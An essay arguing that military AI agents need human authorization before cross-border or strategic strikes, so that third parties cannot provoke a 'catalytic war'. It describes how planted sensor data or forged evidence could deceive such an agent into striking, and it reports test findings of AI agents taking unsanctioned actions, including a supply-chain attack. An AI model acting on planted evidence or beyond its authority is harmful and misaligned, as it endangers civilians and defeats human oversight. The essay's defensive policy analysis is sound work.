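# Requiring human authorization for cross-border and strategic military action by AI agents, to prevent catalytic war

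## Catalytic war and AI agents that can act for a military

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately provokes. The third party, which may be another state or a non-state group, usually deceives one of the two into believing that the other has attacked or is about to. By around 1960, strategists were worried about a catalytic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The worry is more pressing now that militaries can use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, networks or weapons. If such an agent can strike a foreign state on its own authority, whoever deceives the agent may be able to start a war. One possible safeguard is human authorization, in which an accountable person approves the specific act beforehand.

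A small episode from 2016 has some of the elements of catalytic war. On 20 December, by NDTV's account of a New York Times report, a website called AWD News published a fabricated article whose headline had Israel's defence minister threatening to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. The article attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the defence ministry in May. Its first paragraph also contradicted its headline, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, still responded on Twitter on 23 December: "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the story was "entirely false". The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* reports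 a senior Pakistani foreign ministry official's complaint that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction.

The episode falls well short of a catalytic war, because nobody fired anything and it is unclear whether whoever wrote the article wanted a conflict. Still, the story fooled a minister who could have called the foreign ministry to check it. Because he responded with a tweet rather than a missile strike, Israel had a day to deny the story and he could take his response back.

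### Where the idea came from

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, traces the concept of catalytic war to the late 1950s and early 1960s and to what strategists called the "Nth country problem", the trouble each additional nuclear power might cause. A small or new nuclear power could not hope to defeat either superpower, but it might trick them into destroying each other and come out relatively unscathed. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and is unchanged at the end.

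It is uncertain who coined the term "catalytic war". Johnson treats Donald Kobe's article *A theory of catalytic war* as the seminal work, and Kobe (1962) did develop the idea fully there, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. But the phrase was already in use. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology paper dated August 1961, used it without defining it and remarked that writers on nuclear war sometimes added accidental and catalytic war to their lists "as afterthoughts". Something close to the idea, without the word, had appeared in December 1960, when Air Force Magazine reprinted Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. The magazine's introduction listed "mischief-inspired" attack alongside accidental, pre-emptive and false-alarm attack.

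In Kobe's version, as Johnson summarizes it, the third party attacks one nuclear power, which blames its rival and retaliates. The rival, which had done nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Deterrence makes this possible because a nuclear power needs some policy of retaliation for its threats to deter anyone, and a third party can try to trigger that policy. Johnson uses a broader definition. It includes a simulated attack, such as a false alert, that convinces a state it is about to be hit and that striking first is its best or only option. It also includes drawing two nuclear rivals further into a conflict that has already begun. Under this definition, the catalyst needs no nuclear weapon of its own.

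Many strategists thought the original scheme unworkable. The plotter would have to hide its role, because if either superpower found out, the plotter's leaders could expect to be dead soon afterwards, and no plausible gain was worth that risk. Better early-warning systems and better communication between Washington and Moscow then made the deception even harder. Pool thought escalation from a limited war was by far the most important route to nuclear war. Johnson acknowledges, in a shorter version of his argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that no catalytic nuclear war ever happened.

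Johnson answers that the objection assumes a rational state with a lot to lose. A terrorist group with apocalyptic aims may not mind being discovered, and cyber operations, drones and faked media give it inexpensive ways to mislead governments. He seems right about motive, since the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter a group that has no capital city to bomb. His claim about means has weaker support. Johnson concedes that less sophisticated groups probably could not carry out an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. He expects AI to lower that barrier, but in 2021 this was a forecast supported mainly by fictional scenarios.

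### Accidents, misreadings and patrons

States can end up in an unwanted war without a third party provoking it. Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict or crisis that crosses a line at least one side considers important. Escalation can be accidental, as when a machine fails or an operator misreads a screen. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, and no outsider had planted it. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. For example, a state might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, unaware that the radar also serves the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy may then conclude that a nuclear first strike has begun.

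Somebody wants a catalytic war to happen, but writers disagree about how much this matters for classifying it. Pool lists accidental and catalytic war separately. Johnson classifies catalytic war as accidental, arguing that the deceived states never make a properly informed decision to use nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks groups accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as "unintentional". Both approaches are defensible. Johnson is considering the states that end up fighting, and for them the war is a mistake.

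The origin of the mistake matters when designing safeguards, though, because a check that works well against accidents may work badly against a catalytic plot. Engineers can make a random fault less dangerous by adding a second sensor that is unlikely to fail at the same moment, but a deceiver will look for the second sensor and try to fool it too. The deceiver may also run a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work, to hinder attribution, the process of establishing who carried out an attack.

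The political scientist Vipin Narang, writing about regional nuclear powers, later used "catalytic" in a separate sense. He applies it to the posture of a small state that hints it may reveal or use nuclear weapons to make a stronger patron, usually the United States, step in on its behalf. South Africa in the 1980s is one of his cases. Such a state wants protection, so the patron has to know who is asking, whereas a third party that provokes a catalytic war in the older sense wants two other states to fight, normally without either knowing it was involved.

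### What AI agents can do

An AI agent receives a goal, chooses a first step, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or a drone's controls, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this until it finishes or something stops it, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. One instruction from a person can therefore lead to thousands of actions, most of which nobody has reviewed beforehand.

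As of late 2026, militaries use AI largely to sort intelligence, suggest targets and help plan operations, as US forces did in that year's war on Iran. Some drones can also steer themselves through the last part of a flight when jamming cuts the operator's link. Much of this software produces recommendations that an officer then acts on, so it is not an agent in the full sense. Governments disclose little about the agents they use in cyber operations, where an agent could most easily act across a border without human help.

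A civilian test gives a better idea of what is possible there. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks on which a model can practise attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a well-defended company and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak path built in for the model to find. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

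*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The first model to complete an earlier range, a simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, did so only in April.

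The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models, though a military that used such a model for attack would presumably want the safeguards off too. More important, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed on a network with competent defenders. The range also imitated a company's systems, so the result does not prove that an agent could get into a nuclear warning system. It does make Johnson's forecast about falling barriers look better than it did in 2021, because breaking into a hardened corporate network used to take a skilled team and the computing bill for doing it is now a few hundred dollars.

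### What AI agents may do

An AI agent's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what it may do without asking. Armed forces have long distinguished between the two for their personnel. A missile submarine's crew may be physically able to launch, but it is allowed to do so only on an order from the national leadership, unless the leadership has authorized it in advance, which is called predelegation. An agent's authority can likewise be narrow even when it is highly capable.

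The agent's narrow authority is hard to enforce. A developer or commander can write the limit into the agent's instructions, withhold the passwords and network access it would need to go further, or put a physical lock on the weapon. Instructions alone are a weak barrier. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. In October it published an examination of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack on software or a supplier that the real target depends on. It also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. None of these agents was working for a military, but a rule against striking gives little protection if an agent already has everything it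 needs to strike.

Military writers usually describe a person's role in such a system in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each act. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, has to release each missile from a ground station. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only watch and stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles this way, because a sailor deciding shot by shot would be too slow. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the act. Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it.

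These labels depend on which act is being described. A human begins a Harpy strike by launching the weapon towards an area, but no person picks the particular radar it hits. An AI agent can weaken even this link between a human decision and an attack. An officer might tell an agent to keep a military network running during an attack, and the agent might conclude that the quickest way is to disable a server in another country. The officer gave an order and may have been watching a screen the whole time, but nobody decided to attack that country.

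### The proposal

The proposed rule is meant to close that gap by barring AI agents from beginning a strike on a foreign state without a human decision. It would require human authorization for both cross-border and strategic actions. Cross-border actions are physical or cyber acts by one state's forces that take effect in another state's territory, forces or systems. Strategic actions are those that could change whether or how states are at war, such as an attack on an adversary's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A ship's gun could still shoot down an incoming missile without authorization, and software could still sort images and suggest targets. In 2024, the United States and China affirmed a much narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

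The rule is attractive because anyone attempting a catalytic plot would have to fool a person as well as a machine. A person can ring the other government, ask for a second source, or wait for a denial, which Israel issued within a day in 2016. But in that same episode, Asif believed a crude fake even though he had no deadline and plenty of people to ask. Requiring a signature does not guarantee that anyone has checked what they are signing. Many advocates therefore ask for meaningful human control, in which the person has the information, time and power to refuse, although states disagree on the exact test.

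## How a third party could start a war through an AI agent

Suppose a state lets an AI agent guard its military networks and strike back at whoever attacks them. A third party wants this state to fight a rival, so it plants false evidence that the rival is attacking. The agent accepts the evidence and disables a radar on the rival's soil. The rival's commanders see an attack they did nothing to provoke and retaliate, so the two states are now fighting without any armed attack by the third party.

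### From planted evidence to retaliation

An agent's picture of the world comes entirely from data such as sensor readings, network logs, images and reports, so someone who can change that data can change the agent's conclusions without touching a weapon. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that systems built on machine learning are particularly susceptible to manipulation, which could lead to critical errors in judging a threat. It also argues that AI is good at puzzles, such as where a ballistic missile will land, which physical laws settle, but poor at mysteries, such as what a rival government intends. A third party trying to start a war wants the agent to treat the rival's intentions as though the data had settled them.

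The agent then has to decide whom to blame. Attribution is hard in cyberspace because attackers can route an operation through computers in other countries. In 2014, according to NDTV, the former US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden said that the United States was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would strike back at cyber attackers without staff oversight. He warned that someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." That account rests on Snowden's word. MonsterMind, as he described it, would respond to attacks automatically, whereas an AI agent would have more freedom to choose its target and method.

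AI might also help the plotter stay hidden. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics have made it hard to carry out a nuclear attack without being identified, and raises the possibility that AI-made disinformation could obscure who was responsible. The effect of disinformation is still conjecture. In the scheme described here, though, the plotter doesn't have to evade the satellites, because it never launches anything.

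The attacked state correctly identifies whose agent hit it, because its logs and radar tracks lead back to the owner. Its mistaken belief that the owner ordered the strike is much harder to correct than the error in 2016, when Israel could truthfully say that it had never threatened Pakistan. A government whose agent has destroyed a foreign radar can only say that someone tricked the agent, which it would also say if it had ordered the strike.

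The agent could also cause a nuclear crisis without aiming at a nuclear target. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, which could lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

### Where the third party enters a crisis

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has proposed a simple model of how military AI could cause a crisis between states. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides such a crisis into four phases:

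- **Initiation:** an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
- **Action:** other states observe the AI-enabled platform doing something.
- **Effect:** the action kills people or damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
- **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage, fights the military it holds responsible, or retaliates.

The third party belongs in the initiation phase, but Sisson's categories have no obvious place for a terrorist group. Her technical failures include distorted signals only when the distortion is unintentional and comes from the natural world. Her list of government uses includes deliberate corruption and distortion, but this covers the third party only if it is a state. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the US-China dialogue that produced the article, suggests also sorting risks by who initiates them. One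 class would be "nonstate interventions", which would cover a terrorist group.

In Sisson's account, states observe both technical failures and deliberate uses as actions by a military platform. A malfunction, an order and a successful deception could therefore look identical to the harmed state. The third party might also intervene again during the response phase, perhaps by forging evidence that the strike was deliberate while the government whose agent carried it out is trying to explain what happened.

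Human authorization comes between initiation and action. It is the deceived state's last chance to stop the crisis by itself. After the strike, the outcome also depends on the victim and on whether the two governments can reach and believe each other.

### Johnson's scenarios

James Johnson, whose broader definition of catalytic war includes faked attacks, wrote three short fictional scenarios for the Modern War Institute. In the first, a non-state group runs a false-flag cyber operation against two rival states. Each state blames the other. One, convinced that an attack is coming, strikes first, and its rival sees the strike as unprovoked aggression.

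In the second scenario, tension between two states is high. A third party floods social media and crowdsourced mapping sites with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other state cannot tell whether the reports are true. Under pressure from its military command, it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

The third involves a deepfake, a realistic recording made or altered with AI. A state hires hackers to produce a video of another country's senior commanders plotting a surprise attack on a neighbour. The hackers leak it into the neighbour's AI-assisted intelligence system, and the neighbour strikes. The country whose commanders appeared in the video fears losing its leaders to another attack, and escalates.

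The journal version, *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, adds a scenario in which insurgents sponsored by one state fly a swarm of small drones over a rival state. The rival takes the flight as preparation for an attack because it thinks a group without a state sponsor could not field such technology. That inference will get less reliable as the technology gets cheaper. Johnson says all four scenarios assume two nuclear-armed adversaries already in a crisis or period of tension, unequal information, and technology that exists or soon will.

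The scenarios depend heavily on these assumptions. They give little detail about why a government would decide to attack, and a nuclear power with its own satellites would have reasons to doubt a launcher sighting from social media. Johnson acknowledges that the second scenario could end harmlessly if software exposed the fake or the accused state reassured its rival through diplomatic channels. In these scenarios, people still decide whether to strike, and AI mostly forges or sorts the evidence. If an agent with authority to strike replaced them, the third party would no longer have to overcome the doubts of a cabinet or a general staff.

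Forgeries of this kind have already circulated during a conflict. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, found that the voice was AI-generated and the lip movements did not match it. By then, the broadcaster News18 Bangla had aired part of the clip as fact and the Times of India had published a report with a headline presenting it as a Pakistani admission, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*. Fake videos of Indian commanders kept appearing after the fighting stopped, and BOOM, the fact-checking site that published Chatterjee's article, traced a cluster of the accounts behind such material to Pakistan. These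 forgeries look like the work of a rival or its supporters, but a third party could use the same tools.

Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the third party targets both states and convinces each that the other is to blame. This could be worse than deceiving one state, because both governments would have evidence of an attack on their own systems and each would probably take the other's denial as a lie. Any precaution one side took, such as raising its alert level, would look to the other like the next stage of the attack. Johnson thinks the danger is greater where a state plans to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an incoming attack but before anything lands.

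### India and Pakistan in 2019 and 2008

Johnson's main real-world example is the crisis of February 2019. A suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian police in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. According to several reports, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was considering a missile strike if Pakistan did not return the pilot. Lewis notes in *Night of Murder* that the accounts disagree on the number of missiles and that Modi may have been bluffing.

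In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) argues that false stories and doctored images spread through social media during a heated Indian election campaign, inflaming the public and encouraging calls for retaliation. He concludes that it is easy to imagine a motivated outsider turning such a crisis into a nuclear one.

This supports only part of Johnson's argument. The bombing was real, and India would have been under pressure to respond even without doctored images. Nothing he cites shows that a fake deceived the people who planned the airstrike. The false material seems to have made it harder for politicians to show restraint, which a plotter would welcome, but that is much less than tricking a state into a war.

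Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, gives a better reason to worry about 2019. In his memoir, according to the BBC's *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war*, he recalls the Indian side telling him that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. He called Pakistan's army chief, who denied it and believed that India was preparing its own. American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that it was wrong. Pompeo had an interest in making the intervention sound dramatic, and neither government had commented when the BBC reported his claims. If he is right, both states held the false belief that a third party trying to start a war would most want to create, and they gave it up because people had time to make calls. The Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* adds that outsiders, mainly the United States, had been essential to ending each of the four earlier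 crises since the two countries' nuclear tests of 1998.

An episode from 2008 is closer to a true catalytic plot. On 28 November, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Dawn reported that tension was so high that senior presidential staff put the call through without the standard checks, including verifying the caller. Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on "highest alert", according to Reuters. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had phoned from inside a Pakistani jail to raise tensions between the two countries.

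The caller also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American officials ran their own checks and did not put the call through. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* recounts that Rice later rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask about the threat to Zardari. Both countries had people in the loop that night, but only the Americans checked the caller's identity against something he did not control instead of taking his word for it.

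### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this difference could matter. Let *a* be the chance that an agent accepts a deception, *h* the chance that a person then approves the strike, and *r* the chance that the victim retaliates and a war follows. The chance of war from one attempt is *a* × *h* × *r*. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5. If no one has to approve the strike, it always goes ahead once the agent accepts the deception, so *h* is 1 and the chance of war is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10.

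If the agent needs approval from an officer who has a separate source of evidence and wrongly approves one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.01. If the officer sees only the agent's own summary and wrongly approves eight times in ten, the chance is 0.08.

A plotter may try more than once. If each attempt has a chance *p* of causing a war and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one war in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

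| Who approves the strike | *h* | War, per attempt | At least one war in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0.10 | about 65% |
| An officer with independent evidence | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 10% |
| An officer who sees only the agent's summary | 0.8 | 0.08 | about 57% |

Human approval helps only as far as the approver's evidence is independent of the evidence that fooled the agent. An officer with independent evidence removes most of the risk, while an officer who sees only the agent's evidence removes very little, even if both have the same rank, training and legal power to refuse. A rule that required only a signature would treat them as equivalent.

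Ordinary testing can underestimate *h*. An officer who rejects nine out of ten false alarms in an exercise may appear to have an *h* of 0.1, but in the formula *h* covers only the deceptions that the agent has already accepted. These are likely to be the more convincing ones, and an officer who looks at the same data will probably find them convincing too. People also tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, which raises *h* further. Sun writes that in many systems that nominally keep a human in or on the loop, the person's role is often little more than formal approval.

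Adding more approvers does not necessarily fix this. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend requiring several layers of human authorization before any use of nuclear weapons, and training operators to check information against multiple sources and systems. How much the extra layers help depends on that checking. Two officers with separate evidence, each wrong one time in ten, would both wrongly approve only one time in a hundred if their errors were unrelated. If they read the same summary, the second officer will usually repeat the first one's mistake. Sources that look separate can also share an origin. The two Indian news outlets in May 2025 repeated the same forged video, so a system that counted them as two confirmations would have been wrong.

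The example's absolute numbers are meaningless, and Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. The comparison between the rows is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the values of *a* and *r*. If the values of *h* are right, the officer with independent evidence cuts the risk per attempt by 90%, and the officer with the summary cuts it by 20%.

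The other assumptions could raise or lower the totals. Attempts may not be independent, since a government that catches one plot will be more careful afterwards, while a plotter who fails may learn what to change. In a double-sided attack where both states use agents, the plotter has two chances to succeed. If each agent has a 0.2 chance of accepting the deception, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one does is 0.36.

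Retaliation also does not always lead to war. India and Pakistan traded airstrikes in 2019 and then stopped. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) allows for this in a similar formula for how smaller conflicts could draw in great powers, which multiplies the rate of such conflicts by the chances that great powers get involved, that the situation escalates and that de-escalation fails. Including the chance that de-escalation fails would lower every row of the table here in the same proportion. For nuclear retaliation, *r* would also depend on the victim's forces. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, whereas China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

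### The objection that it has never happened

No third party is known to have started a nuclear war or tricked an AI agent into attacking a foreign state. A sceptic can reasonably say that, after more than six decades of worry, this is evidence that the danger is small.

A similar objection to Kempkey and colleagues' argument is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers. They answer that the risk stayed high but was managed successfully, sometimes only barely. Between 1977 and 1984, US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and someone had to assess each one before ruling it out. Kempkey and colleagues credit the outcome partly to communication channels built up over many crises and to leaders having hours rather than seconds to decide. They doubt that these protections will work as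 well in a conflict where both sides use AI.

The answer is only partly convincing. The absence of wars could mean that the danger was managed well or that it was small. As far as anyone knows, the 1,152 alarms were errors rather than deceptions, so they are weak evidence of how often a plot would succeed. They do show that people caught many false warnings when they had the time and means to check them.

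Too few plots are known for the record to be reassuring. The 2008 call is one of the few known apparent attempts to set two nuclear powers against each other, and the caller was probably not the only person with the idea. In January 2010 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that groups linked to al-Qaeda were trying to provoke a conflict, perhaps between India and Pakistan (Dawn, 2010). Even if each attempt had a one in ten chance of causing a war, as in the first row of the table, there would be about a 35% chance that ten attempts would cause none. None of the known cases involved an AI agent with authority to strike, so they are not evidence of how well such an agent would resist a plot.

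Another form of the objection is that leaders would investigate before attacking. Johnson expects them to be less careful in a crisis, when they are inclined to assume the worst about a rival. The South Asian cases suggest that he is too pessimistic, since Pakistan went on alert in 2008 but did not attack, and in 2019 both governments were willing to listen to American reassurances. But in both cases humans still controlled the decision. If an agent can strike on its own authority, leaders will only be able to investigate after it has attacked.

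The objection is therefore a better argument for requiring human authorization than for ignoring the risk. It also depends on people doing the checking when it matters. Zardari's staff skipped their procedure for verifying callers because of the tension after the Mumbai attacks, and a plotter would choose a similarly tense moment to act.

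## Which actions should need a human decision

A rule that said only "a human must approve" would leave a plotter many ways around it. The rule has to specify who approves which act, on what information, how long beforehand, and how long the approval lasts. It also has to exempt some actions, such as shooting down an incoming missile. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that human launch authority over nuclear weapons is a broad political principle, which security agreements must turn into operational safeguards.

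### The parts of the rule

Suppose an agent guarding a military network concludes that a radar in a neighbouring state is helping to guide an attack, and asks permission to disable it.

Whoever decides must be someone whom superiors or a court can later hold responsible. The more serious the possible consequences, the more senior that person should be. A captain can reasonably decide whether to shoot at a drone over the captain's own base, but few governments would want a captain to decide whether to disable a foreign radar, because that could start a war. US doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear weapon operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. For the gravest acts, one person's approval may not be enough. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests requiring more than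 one party to agree before committing a force, a safeguard taken from nuclear practice.

The approval also has to name the act, which is hard when one intrusion involves thousands of small steps. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that each step can look permissible even when the sequence causes harm. An officer who approved commands one at a time, such as a scan or the opening of a file, might never notice the attack. It makes more sense for the officer to approve an effect, such as disabling the radar for six hours. The agent would then have to stop and ask again if it expected a different effect.

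An officer who sees only the agent's summary is a weak check, so some of the officer's information has to come from outside the agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the same point about a national leader who has only an automated system's recommendation. In the radar case, the officer should see the underlying evidence, where it came from, and at least one report from a source the agent does not read.

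The approver needs time to use that information. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. Five seconds is enough to spot an obvious mistake on a screen, but not to call the neighbouring country's defence ministry. For a cross-border strike, a better minimum would be the time the approver needs to complete the required checks.

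Finally, approvals need limits, or they gradually become predelegation. They should expire, since permission given at noon is out of date if the two governments agree a ceasefire at one o'clock. They should also lapse if the target moves or someone withdraws the evidence behind them.

In a complete approval, the regional air commander might permit a network attack on the radar at site 14 for up to six hours, starting no later than 12:30, on the evidence of two named reports. An agent could not honestly read that as permission to attack site 15.

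### Approving a campaign and approving a strike

Armies rarely work from orders this specific. Torges describes how officers at each level of a hierarchy break an order such as "Take and hold this island" into smaller ones, until someone steers a particular ship to particular coordinates. Those officers can question or delay an order that does not fit what they see, and refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If a commander instead tells a lead drone to suppress the air defences in a sector, the drone may divide the job among a swarm by itself, in which case a person has approved the campaign but not the individual targets.

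Approving a campaign means deciding whom to fight and for what purpose, while approving a strike means judging whether a particular target is worth hitting on the current evidence. If only the campaign needs human approval, a third party can plant false evidence afterward, and the agent can act on it without any person having accepted it.

Annett and Giordano (2026) object in *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of a specific strike comes far too late. *Losing the Loop*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, gives this some support, noting that the AI has already ranked and narrowed the information a person sees before deciding. Both are right that an officer who sees only the final target relies on many earlier choices. But someone who shaped those choices weeks earlier cannot catch a forgery that arrives on the day of the strike, so earlier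 involvement should be added to approval of the strike, not replace it.

Having a person approve every strike separately would be a heavy burden in a large war. To prevent catalytic war, it may be enough to require fresh human approval where a deception would do the most damage: when force first crosses a border, when a new state becomes a target, and when an attack might affect nuclear forces. Once two states are openly fighting, their commanders could approve a class of conventional targets for a day at a time with less added risk of catalytic war, although the laws of war would still require care over each target. Permission to fight one state should never extend to another, so an agent that traces an attack to a server in a third country would have to stop and ask for new approval.

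### What "meaningful human control" adds

Meaningful human control requires information, time and the power to refuse. An officer who expects to be punished for delaying an operation has that power formally but not in practice.

Sun Chenghao, in his response to Sisson, argues that human control must be demonstrably real, not just asserted. A military could record what each approver saw, how long they spent reviewing it, and how often they refused. If a unit had approved all of its last 400 requests, its superiors would have reason to check whether the approvers were actually reading them.

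It is less certain that the phrase "meaningful human control" will last. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, Chinese participants in the unofficial US-China dialogue had begun to define the term concretely, while their American counterparts did not use it. US policy uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The two teams keep parallel glossaries and had not agreed on a single one when the Modern Diplomacy article appeared. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) records a new term as recently as January 2026.

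*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers either phrase to "in the loop", even without firm definitions, because both focus on what the person is supposed to do. That seems right, but two governments could sign the same wording and still build very different systems. They may find it easier to agree on who must see what, and for how long, than on what counts as "meaningful".

### Sorting the actions

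The case for requiring a fresh human decision depends mainly on whether another state could reasonably see the action as an act of war or preparation for one, and on whether waiting for a person would do more harm than acting on a mistake. The table applies both tests to seven actions.

| Action | Fresh human decision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Always, by the national leadership | Nobody can undo it, and a mistake could kill millions |
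| Interference with a rival's NC3 | Always, by the national leadership | The rival may think a nuclear first strike has begun and fear losing its ability to retaliate |
| First strike on a foreign state | Always, by the national leadership | This is the act that a third party plotting a catalytic war wants |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Yes, by a senior official | It can harm civilians and spread beyond its target, and the victim will blame the agent's owner |
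| Raising alert levels | Yes, if a rival could notice | It injures nobody, but a rival may raise its own alert in response |
| Intercepting an incoming missile | No, within limits that a person has set beforehand | Waiting may cost lives, and the interceptor is aimed only at the missile |
| Gathering intelligence | No for watching from outside; yes for entering a foreign system | A photograph changes nothing on the ground, but a victim may mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack |

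The last three rows are the most debatable. An agent that detects a threat could reasonably send its own side's crews to shelters without asking a human, since a rival would probably not see this or care. The case for requiring a human decision is stronger for sending bombers into the air, because a rival is more likely to notice and misread it. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert after the hoax call of 2008, and Indian commanders who noticed could have mistaken this for preparation to attack.

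Intelligence gathering is hard to classify because the same techniques are used for spying and attack. Someone who breaks into a missile-warning network to read its files can usually also alter them, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder plans to do.

### What Kahl, Sun, Jiang and Sisson propose

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, suggests two pledges that the United States and China could make. Under the first, each side would require affirmative human authorization before its forces, including AI-enabled platforms, used any weapon in peacetime and routine encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts the other side's aircraft or a ship shadows another at sea. If a third party fed false position data to an armed drone following a Chinese destroyer, making the destroyer appear to be turning to attack, the drone could warn its operator but could not fire without human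 authorization.

The pledge would be useful because such encounters are frequent and a shot could escalate quickly. But it might not cover a crisis, when a plotter would probably act, because the two governments might disagree about whether a crisis still counts as peacetime. They might also disagree about whether a cyber operation is a weapon. A US-China pledge also would not cover India and Pakistan, where the closest known cases occurred.

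Kahl's second pledge is that neither side would use AI to interfere with the other's NC3. It would add to the 2024 affirmation by the two countries' presidents, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

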